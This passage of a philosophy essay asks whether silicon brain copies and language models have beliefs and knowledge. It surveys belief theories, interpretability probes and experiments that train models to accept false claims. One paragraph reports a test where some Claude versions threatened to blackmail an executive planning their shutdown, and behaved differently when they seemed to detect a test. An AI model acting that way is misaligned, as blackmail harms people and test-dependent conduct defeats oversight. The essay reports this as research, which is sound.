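Chalmers grants that the idea of Joe contains no contradiction, and argues only that we have good reason to think nobody like him could exist. Some people with brain damage do insist that they can see when they are blind, but Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's is not.

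Chalmers also extends the argument to Block's population and Searle's room. The surgeon could replace each neuron with a tiny person, and these people could then take over one another's duties, keeping written records, until only one was left. If the records preserved the brain's organisation, there would still be experience, though Chalmers does not expect it to belong to the person doing the work.

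Step 4 has come under attack from two philosophers, Sebastián and Martínez. In a 2024 paper that Mogensen discusses, they let H stand for how vivid an experience is and suppose that it changes over time according to the equation

rate of change of H = LH + H³ − H⁵

where L depends on how many neurons are active. As long as L stays just above −0.25, H can remain steady at about 0.71. If L drops just below −0.25, the only steady value left is zero, so a tiny loss of neurons makes vivid experience collapse. Mogensen replies that they give no positive reason to think that experience obeys an equation like this. He adds that H would still pass through every value on the way down, so the experience would fade after all, perhaps quickly.

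### Fading beliefs

Chalmers's conclusion is about experience. A parallel argument for belief would start by supposing that Robot believes nothing. Belief would then have to stop abruptly or fade somewhere between the person and Robot. Replacing one neuron seems no more likely to end all of someone's beliefs than to end all their experiences, so the remaining possibility is that belief fades.

But if Joe's beliefs fade, he does not become massively mistaken about himself. He still says he believes Paris is the capital of France, but if that belief has faded, so has his belief that he has it. In the original argument, Joe is badly wrong because his judgments stay the same while his experience fades.

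The original argument therefore depends on an assumption about belief. Chalmers says that Joe judges his experiences to be vivid "on a functional construal of judgment". He adds that even without this construal, it is very implausible that a change of material could give someone significant *new* judgments. This safer claim is enough to answer the case of the patient who secretly knows she is going blind, but the argument about Joe also requires his *old* judgments to survive. Someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness can say that those judgments fade along with the experiences they are about. Using fading qualia to show that the copy is conscious, and then using its consciousness to show that it has beliefs, would therefore be close to circular.

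A smaller operation is harder for the doubter to explain. Suppose a single group of cells stores a woman's belief that whales are mammals, and the surgeon replaces only those cells with chips. (Brains probably do not store beliefs so neatly.) Someone then tells her that all mammals breathe air, and she uses her living neurons to conclude that whales breathe air. The doubter has to count this conclusion as a belief. But if the chips hold no belief about whales, she has reached it from only one of the two premises it requires. It is simpler to say that she still believes whales are mammals, and that part of this belief is now in silicon.

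The doubter could compare the chips to a notebook. If the woman had written "whales are mammals" in a notebook and forgotten it, she could look it up and draw the same conclusion, but nobody thinks a notebook believes anything. She would form the belief when she read the page. Perhaps her living neurons likewise form it when the chips' signals reach them. This answer is coherent but becomes harder to give as the surgery goes on, because less living tissue is left to form the belief.

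### Whether to take the copy's word for it

The copy will of course say that it means what it says. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, explains why this should not persuade anyone who doubted it. His subject is consciousness, but the reasoning also applies to belief, as a short calculation shows. Let *B* be the claim that the copy has beliefs and *R* the fact that it says it has. The odds on *B* after hearing the copy are

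P(*B*, given *R*) / P(not *B*, given *R*) = [P(*R*, given *B*) / P(*R*, given not *B*)] × [P(*B*) / P(not *B*)]

The copy behaves like the person whether or not it has beliefs, so it is equally likely to say this in both cases. The fraction in square brackets on the left is therefore 1, and the doubter's odds do not change.

Schwitzgebel turns this into an objection to the fading qualia argument. The argument is meant for people who are unsure whether Robot is conscious. These people do not trust Robot's reports about its experiences, or they would not need an argument. But a brain with one neuron left is almost exactly like Robot, so they should not trust its reports either, and it is unclear where along the series they should start trusting them. They could extend their trust in ordinary people towards Robot, or their distrust of Robot towards ordinary people, but Step 6 assumes that they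 will trust Joe.

He also explains how Joe could be wrong about his own experience. Suppose that one part of the brain monitors experience by querying the other parts, and that the surgeon has replaced the visual areas but not the monitor. The monitor receives the same signals as before, so it will report vivid red whether or not Joe experiences it. Similarly, someone with perfect eyesight will call a red tree green if she looks at it through a device that turns red light green.

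Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, had used the same idea against a second argument of Chalmers's, meant to show that the copy's experiences are also the same kind as the person's. In this argument, a switch moves a person back and forth between a neural circuit and a silicon one. If silicon gave rise to different experiences, the person's experience would keep changing between red and blue, and she would never notice. Schwitzgebel thought this was not at all absurd if the rest of the brain was receiving the same signals. One reader defended Chalmers by pointing out that he never claimed to have found a contradiction, only something we have good reason not to expect. That describes Chalmers's claim fairly, but Schwitzgebel's point is that we should expect a person to miss the change in just this kind of case.

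Block makes a similar criticism in a 2023 book. Chalmers says nothing is wrong with Joe's mind, because it has the same organisation as a healthy one. According to Mogensen, Block replies that this begs the question, because if Joe's introspection is misfiring completely, that is a malfunction, whatever his organisation. Mogensen agrees that Chalmers needs to justify his assumption about introspection better, but would not be surprised if someone managed to do so, since Joe's situation is so bizarre.

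Schwitzgebel does not reject Chalmers's conclusion, and argues for a similar one in a different way. He reasons that many intelligent species with structures very different from ours probably exist elsewhere in the universe, and that if only a few had the right material for consciousness, humans would be remarkably lucky to be among them. This reasoning seems to apply at least as well to belief. If aliens built telescopes and argued about what they saw, it would be odd to say that they believed nothing because they lacked neurons. But while the argument supports the view that other materials could work, it does not show that silicon is one of them.

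### Mogensen's way out

Mogensen accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that conscious people can usually judge their own experiences accurately. He argues that Robot might still lack consciousness, if two things are true:

- Consciousness has vague boundaries, so there can be cases in which it is indeterminate whether someone is conscious.
- A conscious experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain, and its parts are conscious only because they belong to that pattern.

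He compares the surgery to replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some point it is indeterminate whether there is still a *bronze* of Aristotle on the pedestal, but it never becomes a bronze of Plato, and its outline never blurs. Suppose that seeing the basketball game is a certain pattern of *brain* activity. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes indeterminate whether it still counts as brain activity. So Joe never sees dull pink uniforms. It is indeterminate whether he sees them as bright red, and he definitely has no other experience. Since he never definitely has an experience that he misjudges, the objection in step 6 does not apply.

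The second assumption covers the case where a surgeon replaces all the visual areas first. If the parts are conscious only as parts of the whole, Joe's sounds cannot remain definitely conscious while his sights disappear. That would rule out the outcome one might otherwise expect, in which Joe loses his sight but keeps his hearing and his headache, and is badly wrong about what he is experiencing.

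Both assumptions are controversial. Some scientists think local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience, which counts against the second. But Mogensen points out that people might not always be able to report such activity, so this theory would also undermine Chalmers's claim that people are good judges of their own experience. Chalmers himself accepts a version of the second assumption, with some caveats.

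A doubter could use the same reasoning to deny that the copy believes anything. They could say that a belief is a pattern of brain activity, and that halfway through the surgery it is indeterminate whether the patient has any beliefs. Vagueness is no obstacle, since people often half believe or half remember things. But Mogensen's reply only allows for a biological theory, without giving us a reason to accept one. The reasons people have for thinking that a headache is a kind of brain activity may not apply to the belief that whales are mammals.

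### Whether belief requires consciousness

Whether the copy believes anything therefore depends partly on whether it is conscious, but only if belief requires consciousness. There are four combinations:

| | Consciousness depends only on functional organisation | Consciousness depends on biology that silicon lacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief requires consciousness** | The copy is conscious and has beliefs | The copy has neither |
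| **Belief depends only on its role** | The copy is conscious and has beliefs | The copy has beliefs but feels nothing |

Chalmers defends the view in the table's left-hand column. Mogensen describes Block as arguably the best-known living defender of a biological theory of consciousness, and Block again ties consciousness to biology in a 2025 paper. If Block is right, whether the copy would believe anything depends on which row of the table is correct.

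The best argument for the top row is that something has to determine what a belief is about. Pylyshyn noted that people can treat the same state of a computer as a number, a letter or a word. Searle concluded that the state's meaning comes from the people who use the computer. But a woman's belief that whales are mammals is about whales whether or not anyone interprets her. When she consciously thinks about whales, she does not have to work out what her thought is about. Consciousness may therefore be what gives thoughts a meaning for the thinker, and a system without it may have only states that other people can interpret.

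Pylyshyn answered that interpreters have much less freedom to decide what a machine's states are about once it has senses, draws inferences and deals with both objects and speakers. The silicon copy does all of this, and if its states are about anything, it would be perverse to read its whale thoughts as thoughts about trains. Searle was not persuaded, because even if the character for egg foo yung in his room were causally connected to egg foo yung, the man would still have no idea what it stands for. But Searle is again looking for understanding in the man, and the copy has no man inside it who ought to understand and does not.

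Beliefs that nobody is thinking about are also a problem for the view in the top row. A woman in dreamless sleep still believes that whales are mammals. Those who tie belief to consciousness therefore usually require only that a believer be *capable* of conscious states, which the sleeping woman is and an unconscious copy is not. Searle took this position in 1979, though he admitted that he did not know how to demonstrate it. Yet the woman's belief about whales can shape what she does for years while she hardly ever thinks of it consciously, and it is hard to say what her capacity to feel a headache or see a sunset adds to that belief.

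The view in the bottom row starts from what beliefs explain. In an example of Pylyshyn's, a person runs out of a building because he believes it is on fire. The copy would run out too, because it had smelled smoke. It would stop if someone told it that the smell was only burnt toast, and it would warn its friends if it wanted them to be safe. Even an unconscious copy would have some state that arose from the evidence in the right way, combined with its other states to produce these effects, and disappeared when the evidence changed. We could call this state something other than a belief, but the new word would have the same role in every explanation of what the copy does. This argument does not apply to the lookup-table machine, which has no state that changes and combines with others in this way.

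That argument doesn't seem to me to be a proof, because it assumes that there is nothing more to a belief than what it explains.

It is still the better account of ordinary beliefs, such as those about whales, fires and coffee mugs, because these beliefs have the same effects whether or not anyone is conscious of them.

Beliefs about one's own experience raise a further difficulty. If the copy stubs its toe, it will have a state with all the causes and effects of the belief that it is in pain. On the view in the bottom row, that state is a belief. But if the copy feels nothing, the belief is false, even though the woman's belief is true when she stubs her own toe. The copy would then agree with her about everything in the outside world but be wrong whenever it said that something hurt.

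## Whether present AI systems have beliefs

A language model resembles a person only in some of what it writes, and nobody has shown that it reaches its answers by the steps a brain would take. At best, the argument about the silicon copy shows that running on silicon doesn't prevent a model from having beliefs. Any reason to think that it has them must come from a theory of belief and evidence that the model fits that theory.

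In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain how these models work. The program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through many layers of computation, which change the numbers and carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Researchers call the numbers at a given layer its activations. At the end, the model gives every possible next token a probability. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. The program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Engineers train the model to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, and then train it further to produce answers that people rate highly.

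The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein think this confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, and people have many true beliefs because true beliefs helped. A model might likewise track what is true because this helps it predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as a hypothesis to test.

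### What each theory of belief requires

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, apply the main theories of belief to language agents, which are programs built around a language model, with files that record each agent's observations, goals and plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. The program records in English what each resident observes. The language model, a version of GPT-3.5, picks out the important notes, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. One resident, which started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited everyone in town, asked them what they would like to do there and included their suggestions in its plan.

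On Daniel Dennett's interpretive view, a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour well. The party planner qualifies, because its long series of conversations would be hard to explain without the goal of a party. The view may attribute beliefs to too many things, though, since someone could predict a thermometer's reading by supposing that it believes the room is warm. Dennett answers that attributing beliefs must predict behaviour better than treating the thing as a physical object or an artefact, and for a thermometer it doesn't. For a language model it often does, since nobody can work out its answer about French history from the billions of numbers inside it. But a user could also predict that answer by asking what a well-informed assistant would write, and the beliefs used in the prediction might then belong to an imaginary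 assistant rather than to the model.

Dispositional theories identify a belief with a tendency to act in certain ways. According to Robert Stalnaker, people who believe something are disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy their desires if that belief and their other beliefs were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents have beliefs on this kind of view, as do some much simpler learning programs. An ordinary chatbot is a harder case because its tendencies can change with the wording of a question, which makes it unclear which belief they amount to. Schwitzgebel's version also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences. Someone who believes a coffee mug is on the desk, for example, is disposed to feel surprise if it is not there. He would count a machine with the right behaviour and inferences but no experiences as a borderline believer. Goldstein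 and Kirk-Giannini reply that he gives no argument that a theory of belief explains more by including experience.

Fodor thought that beliefs are inner representations that can be true or false, have causes and effects, and largely fit the generalisations of everyday psychology. The sentences in a Smallville resident's files seem to meet these conditions. "The café closes at eight" is true or false, and it changes what the resident does when the program feeds it to the language model. Fodor also held that people think in an inner language, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that the residents' language of thought is English. But a sentence in a notebook would meet the conditions in much the same way, even though a notebook has no beliefs. If the resident believes the sentence, that must be largely because of what the language model does with it.

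David Lewis's common-sense functionalism starts from truisms about the mind, such as the one linking dark clouds, the belief that it will rain, the desire to stay dry and umbrellas. Replacing the mental terms with variables gives what philosophers call a Ramsey sentence:

There are states *x* and *y* such that dark clouds tend to cause *x*, and *x* and *y* together tend to cause taking an umbrella.

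A complete version would include all the truisms, and the belief that it will rain would be whatever state fitted the place of *x*. The programmers designed the agents' files to work as such truisms describe, so on this theory the agents have beliefs almost by design. But it is hard to say how many of the truisms must hold. People's beliefs also come from seeing and hearing, last for years and affect how they feel, while a Smallville resident gets its observations as written descriptions.

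Psychofunctionalists define belief by the role that science finds it plays in human minds, rather than by truisms about belief. A language agent is so different from a person internally that it may well not have beliefs under this definition. Critics call the theory chauvinistic because an intelligent alien whose memory worked differently from ours would also not count as having beliefs. Block discussed this charge in 1978.

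Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right that most of these theories credit language agents with beliefs, but the number of theories that agree is weak evidence that the agents have them. On Dennett's and Stalnaker's views, and on Pelczar's input-output functionalism, belief depends mainly on behaviour, so a good enough imitation of a believer will count as one. The agents meet Fodor's and Lewis's criteria largely because programmers gave them files in the form of beliefs. Anyone who thinks that believing requires caring about something will reject all these conclusions. We can also conclude little from the theories about an ordinary chatbot, which may answer from its training without any such file.

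### A believer or a character

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever call ChatGPT "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" that can know, believe, desire and wonder, in a passage from their 2025 book quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026). They argue that people make sense of chatbots by attributing many attitudes and abilities to them at once. For example, a user who accepts "Paris" as an answer assumes that the chatbot understood the question, believes Paris is the capital of France and is trying to help.

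Cappelen and Dever say that current models keep seeming like real speakers, whereas ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, soon stops seeming like one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* objects that models can become less accurate over long conversations, and that even consistent performance would not show that people are right to attribute beliefs to them. People credited ELIZA with understanding on very little evidence, and a more convincing chatbot could make them more likely to repeat the mistake.

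Shanahan and two colleagues suggested in 2023 that a chatbot plays a character, and that words like "believes" apply to the character. Their example was the game of twenty questions, in which a person picks an object and sticks to it. A chatbot may say it has picked one, but if the user returns to the same point in the game several times and asks for the answer, it may name a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier replies. In that case it never had a belief about which object it had picked.

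A later experiment complicates this picture by showing that a choice can exist inside a model before it appears in the text. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) described a way to read which words a model's activations make it more likely to use later. The researchers asked Claude, the company's own model, to think of a sport without naming it and then to name it. Before Claude answered "soccer", they found a pattern for "soccer" in its activations. When they replaced the pattern with an equally strong one for "rugby", Claude answered "rugby". But they took the reading immediately before the answer, so a model might still not keep to one choice through twenty questions.

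An actor can play a chemist by reciting lines that somebody else wrote, but a language model has to produce the lines itself. If it can answer a real chemist's questions correctly, something in the system must be keeping track of the chemistry. The role-play interpretation is therefore a good reason to ask who or what holds a belief, but it does not show that the system has no states like beliefs.

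Chalmers (2025) asks what people are talking to when they talk to a language model. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes the trained model from the product built around it. Lin also distinguishes three places where a product can keep information: the model's weights (the numbers set during training), the text of the current conversation, and outside storage such as saved notes. Each suggests a different candidate for what holds the beliefs, and the character the model plays is another.

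| Possible believer | Example of a belief | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | Paris is the capital of France | Further training |
| One conversation | The user's dog is called Rufus | The end of the conversation |
| The whole product, with its saved notes | The user is allergic to nuts | Someone deleting the note |
| The character | The sun goes round the earth, said in the role of a medieval monk | The end of the role-play |

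One model can run thousands of conversations at once. If one user mentions a meeting on Tuesday and another mentions one on Thursday, it would be odd to say that the model believes "the meeting" is on both days. It makes more sense to say that each conversation has its own belief. Facts learned in training are available in every conversation, so it is natural to attribute beliefs about them to the model itself.

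The monk's astronomy seems to belong only to the character. Anthropic found that when Claude plays someone other than itself, patterns for "fictional" and "disclaimer" appear at the start of each turn. But the usual helpful assistant might also be a character, which engineers have made the default. In one example, a user mentions a dose of medication, seemingly unaware that it is dangerous. After the later stages of training, patterns for "WARNING" and "dangerous" appear while the model is still reading the message. Before those stages, they appear only once the model starts its reply, and its activity while reading seems to track the user's point of view.

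### One claim and four conditions

Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but this is hard to do with a language model because it cannot collect winnings. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein thought that models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. They proposed looking for beliefs inside the model instead, where researchers can read every activation, change any of them and start again from exactly the same state. Agents that work through long tasks now give researchers more behaviour to observe.

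They are looking for something in the activations that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses to work out what to write. The usual tool is a probe, a separate program that reads only the activations and classifies the sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for calling such a state belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree. For the claim "Paris is in France", they would work as follows:

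- **Accuracy:** The probe should classify this claim as true, "Paris is in Spain" as false, and most other settled claims correctly. Otherwise true beliefs would not help to explain why the model performs well.
- **Coherence:** "France contains Paris" should get the same result and "Paris is not in France" the opposite one. If the probe gives the claim a probability of 0.98, it should give the denial 0.02. It should give "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" no more than 0.98.
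- **Uniformity:** The same method of reading the activations should work for unrelated claims, such as "Seven is larger than two."
- **Use:** If researchers shift the activations for the claim towards "false", the model should become less likely to call it true. It should also become less likely to recommend a French phrasebook to someone going to Paris.

Meeting one condition is not enough. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell built probes that appeared to be very accurate. Herrmann and Levinstein then tested them on negative sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve, even after the probes had some training on other negative sentences. The probes were apparently detecting something that usually accompanies truth. It is hard to rule out such a confusion because researchers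 can test accuracy only on settled claims, most of which are also widely believed and easy to verify online.

Some evidence also counts against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the pattern separating true statements from false ones could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. A model might therefore track truth in different ways for different kinds of statements. Herrmann and Levinstein say that it would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single state that represents what it believes.

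The accuracy condition is only a starting point, because beliefs can be false. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that whoever controls a model's training could give it terrible beliefs, much as Descartes imagined a demon deceiving him about everything.

### Training a model on false claims

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did something like this on a small scale. They chose 24 false claims, ranging from plausible news to absurd physics, and tried to make models treat them as true. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, a language model wrote tens of thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents in which the claim was true. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents and the same number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they stated the claim in the prompt or edited the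 model's weights directly.

They tested whether a model used a false claim in tasks that didn't mention it. They asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The trained and prompted models generally used the false claims, while the directly edited models mostly did not.

The researchers then challenged the models, either by telling them that their training had included something false and that they should answer from common sense, or by having Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns. The trained models usually kept to all but the most absurd claims, while the prompted models often gave up the claims they had been given. Letting a trained Qwen3-32B reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, had no consistent effect. The researchers also asked a model to pretend that a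 claim was true. It did well on direct questions, but much worse when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. The trained models do not seem to have been pretending.

Some results fit belief less well. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text. It also made no difference whether the training documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none, though it did matter that they stated the claim directly and agreed with each other. A person would usually give more weight to a respected journal than to an anonymous page.

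Slocum and colleagues also looked inside the models, using probes trained on ordinary true and false statements. The probes classified most of the false claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. Prompting produced this result as well as training, which suggests that the test is not very demanding. They therefore tried a stricter one on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which they trained on 20 true and 20 false claims. They added 20 claims that the model had not been trained on, built probes using all but one of the 60, and tested each probe on the one left out. The probes identified most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of five about earlier events.

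Even when a probe can pick out a false claim, the model may not disbelieve it. One of the probes relied partly on how normal a statement seemed, and the made-up documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to accept any claim placed between special markers in its prompt. An ordinary Qwen3-8B often goes along with such a claim but says it comes from the prompt. They counted only answers that treated the claim as the model's own information. On simple questions about claims the model had not seen in training, the share of such answers rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 other claims and 86% after training on 10,000. The trained model also invented supporting details. But when users pushed back, it gave up claims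 more often than models trained on a single claim did.

Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" here to mean "behaves as if it believes." To look for hidden disbelief, they used Anthropic's technique to count how often words like "false" and "wrong" appeared in the activations. For false claims, the original model's count was high, while the trained model's was about as low as for true claims. They also rewarded some models for not mentioning the prompt, and warn that this makes the results harder to trust, because a model may have learned to leave out what the researchers were looking for.

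These results bear on the residents of Smallville, whose memories reach the language model through its prompt. If a memory contradicted something the model had learned in training, a few hard questions might make the resident abandon it. Most memories are less at risk, since nothing in the model's training contradicts a claim such as that the café closes at eight. But even that memory is like a diary entry that its owner has to reread every morning, and the belief, if there is one, arises only when the model reads it.

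Training a model on one false claim also has side effects that are unusual in a person. According to Sutradhar and Roger, models trained this way lose much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones. A person who is misled about the right temperature for baking cakes does not become less sure whether Hogwarts is real.

### Concepts that a model can report and use

The technique Sutradhar and Roger borrowed is called the Jacobian lens. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, explain that it estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the probability of each word, now or later in the text. They average this effect over a thousand sample texts to find a pattern for each word that makes the model more likely to use that word in general, not just in one context. They call the set of these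 patterns the J-space.

Most of their examples come from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8". The pattern for "spider" appears partway through the computation, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced this pattern with the one for "ant", the answer became "6". They also replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" while the model answered questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. The answers changed to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan.

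This is good evidence that the condition of use is met. Changing one internal state altered four different answers, each in the appropriate way, as changing a belief about which country is under discussion should. But the patterns stand for concepts, and a person can have a concept in mind, such as a spider, without believing anything about it. In the example about legs, the pattern looks like the conclusion that the animal is a spider because of its role in the computation.

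According to Anthropic, only a few dozen of these patterns are active at any moment, and together they make up under 10% of the model's internal activity. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently and found facts in passages about as well as before, but its success at reasoning in several steps fell almost to zero. The researchers also gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to.

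A person who did this would seem to believe two things at once about what language the passage was in. The model may instead have a practical ability to write in Spanish that does not depend on any belief about the language, much as people can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. Either way, a single answer does not reveal what information the model uses elsewhere.

A psychofunctionalist might find these results more interesting than a good conversation, because they concern how the system is organised. According to global workspace theory, an influential neuroscientific theory, information becomes available for report and reasoning when the brain broadcasts it from a small shared channel to many specialised systems. Gurnee and colleagues found that J-space patterns were connected to far more parts of the network than ordinary patterns were, in some places about a hundred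 times as many. But they do not claim that the model has the whole architecture the theory describes. In the brain, signals circulate back and forth, whereas the model broadcasts them in a single pass through its layers. It also has no obvious counterpart to the brain's separate systems for processing different inputs.

Many of the people who ran these experiments on false claims and the J-space are Anthropic employees or took part in its research programme. Anthropic has published code for the lens, so researchers elsewhere can check at least part of this work on models whose weights are public.

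### What talk of belief predicts and where it misleads

Treating a model as having beliefs is sometimes the easiest way to predict what it will do. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and found evidence that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Some earlier versions of Claude had threatened to blackmail him, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. Before it had written anything, its activations contained patterns for "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers turned off the patterns connected with being tested, it sometimes threatened blackmail.

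The natural description is that the model believed the situation was staged, and that this partly explains its good behaviour. If so, we would expect the model to behave worse when it believed a situation was real, and we could test this by making the situation seem less staged. We could not make this prediction knowing only that the model predicts the next token. The description does not require the model to be conscious or to believe things in every way that people do.

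Saying that an AI system has beliefs misleads people when they also attribute the rest of a human mind to it. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* that even a short video can increase such attributions. They randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch either no video or a short one presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. These three presentations followed Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its physical causes, by its purpose, or by its beliefs and intentions. Participants then rated how far language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. Those who watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the others.

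Chen and colleagues found the same effect in a second experiment nine months later, with 604 people. They also asked participants to look up facts using a model's answers. People who had watched the video about machines, which explained how a model generates text, were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. The video may have reminded them that parts of a model's answer can disagree with each other.

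Ordinary grammar may encourage the same mistake. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb makes ChatGPT sound like a speaker who intends to inform someone. People generally expect such a speaker to stand by what they said, remember it tomorrow and mention any doubts. None of these expectations is reliable for a language model. A model that has just used a false law of gravity in a calculation may reject the law when asked to check someone else's work. A user who mentions a nut allergy on Monday may get a recipe with almonds on Friday, because the product never saved the information or did not give it to the model in the new conversation.

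## What knowledge requires beyond belief

Suppose the silicon copy believes what the person believed. Premise 4 also requires some of those beliefs to be knowledge, so they must be true, and the copy must not be right merely by luck.

Philosophers used to say that a person knows something if she believes it, it is true, and she has good reasons for believing it. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, gave two cases against this definition. In the first, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but he doesn't know it, because he has never counted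 the coins that make it true.

Gettier assumed only that people can have good reasons for a false belief, and that someone who deduces a conclusion from a well-supported belief also has good reasons for the conclusion.

### Reliable routes to a belief

Goldman argued in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) that whether a belief is justified depends on what causes or sustains it. In one example, a surgeon puts a man's brain into a particular state, and anyone in that state automatically believes that he is in it. The man's belief must be true, but it simply appeared in his mind and he has no justification for it.

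Goldman proposed that a justified belief comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, a view known as reliabilism. Sight and careful reasoning are such processes, while wishful thinking and guesswork are not. Inference depends on the beliefs it starts from, so Goldman required only that those beliefs be justified and that inference mostly lead to true conclusions when they are true. Memory can be treated the same way.

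Smith's methods were reliable, so a reliabilist needs a further condition to exclude luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes two that other philosophers have proposed. According to "sensitivity", a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. According to "safety", she knows it only if she would be right whenever she believed it, though philosophers usually consider only situations much like her own.

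Reliabilism is a historical theory, so it allows that two people could be in the same mental state today but only one have a justified belief, because they came to the belief in different ways. This may be a problem for the silicon copy, which has the woman's present state but a very different past.

### The parked car

A woman parks her car in bay 40 of a car park and goes home. Engineers scan her brain while she sleeps, and in the morning they start a silicon copy in the same state as her brain when she wakes. She and the copy both believe that the car is in bay 40.

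The woman saw the bay and remembers it. The copy's belief comes from the same experience through one extra step, the scan, which preserves information much as memory does. If she had parked in bay 12, the copy would have woken up believing that the car was in bay 12. Suppose, using invented numbers, that memories like hers are right 95% of the time and that the scanner preserves 99% of them. The copy will then be right about 94% of the time, since 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94. If 95% reliability is enough for the woman to know where her car is, it would be odd to deny that the copy knows because it is one percentage point less reliable.

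Goldman might have resisted this, because he thought the relevant processes had to be inside the believer. The scanner is outside the copy, so from the copy's point of view the belief simply appears, as it did in the surgeon's patient. But the surgeon's action had nothing to do with whether the man had reason to believe anything, whereas the scanner passes on a belief that the woman formed by looking. People also gain knowledge through outside processes when somebody tells them something. The comparison is imperfect, because a listener can judge whether a speaker seems honest and the copy has no chance to assess the scanner. If the copy found out that the engineers often altered memories, it would have to check the car park before it could claim to know.

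It is also unclear which process has to be reliable. PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* explains that any belief comes from many types of process at once, such as seeing, seeing in good conditions, and seeing in good conditions at this very place and time. The copy's belief likewise comes from "remembering", "receiving a scan" and "receiving a scan from these engineers on a Tuesday", which may not be equally reliable. In *Algorithm and Parameters*, Lyons proposes to classify each process by the detailed procedure that turns inputs into outputs and any psychological variables that affect it. By this standard, the woman and the copy use the same process to recall the bay. The proposal is less helpful with the scan, which is not a psychological process in either of them.

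Changing the story changes who knows.

| What happened overnight | Is the car in bay 40? | Does the woman know? | Does the copy know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the car | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the scan is an acceptable route |
| Her brother moved it to bay 12 | No | No | No |
| Her brother borrowed it and, when he returned, found only bay 40 free | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Nobody touched the car, and the copy's state arose by chance instead of from a scan | Yes | Yes | No |

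In the first three cases, the copy does as well as the woman. Even the sensitivity condition gives the same result for both. On a strict reading, neither knows where the car is, even when nobody has touched it, because both would still have believed it was in bay 40 if her brother had moved it. Both can meet the safety condition, as long as people rarely move her car at night.

The two do differ when a thought includes "my" or "I". The woman is right if she thinks "my car is in bay 40", but the copy would be wrong to think so, because it doesn't own a car. It would also be wrong to think "I parked it there". The copy can avoid the mistake by thinking of the car as the silver one that the woman drives. Still, the example shows that two systems with the same organisation can differ in whether their beliefs are true, because they are different individuals.

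### Surroundings and content

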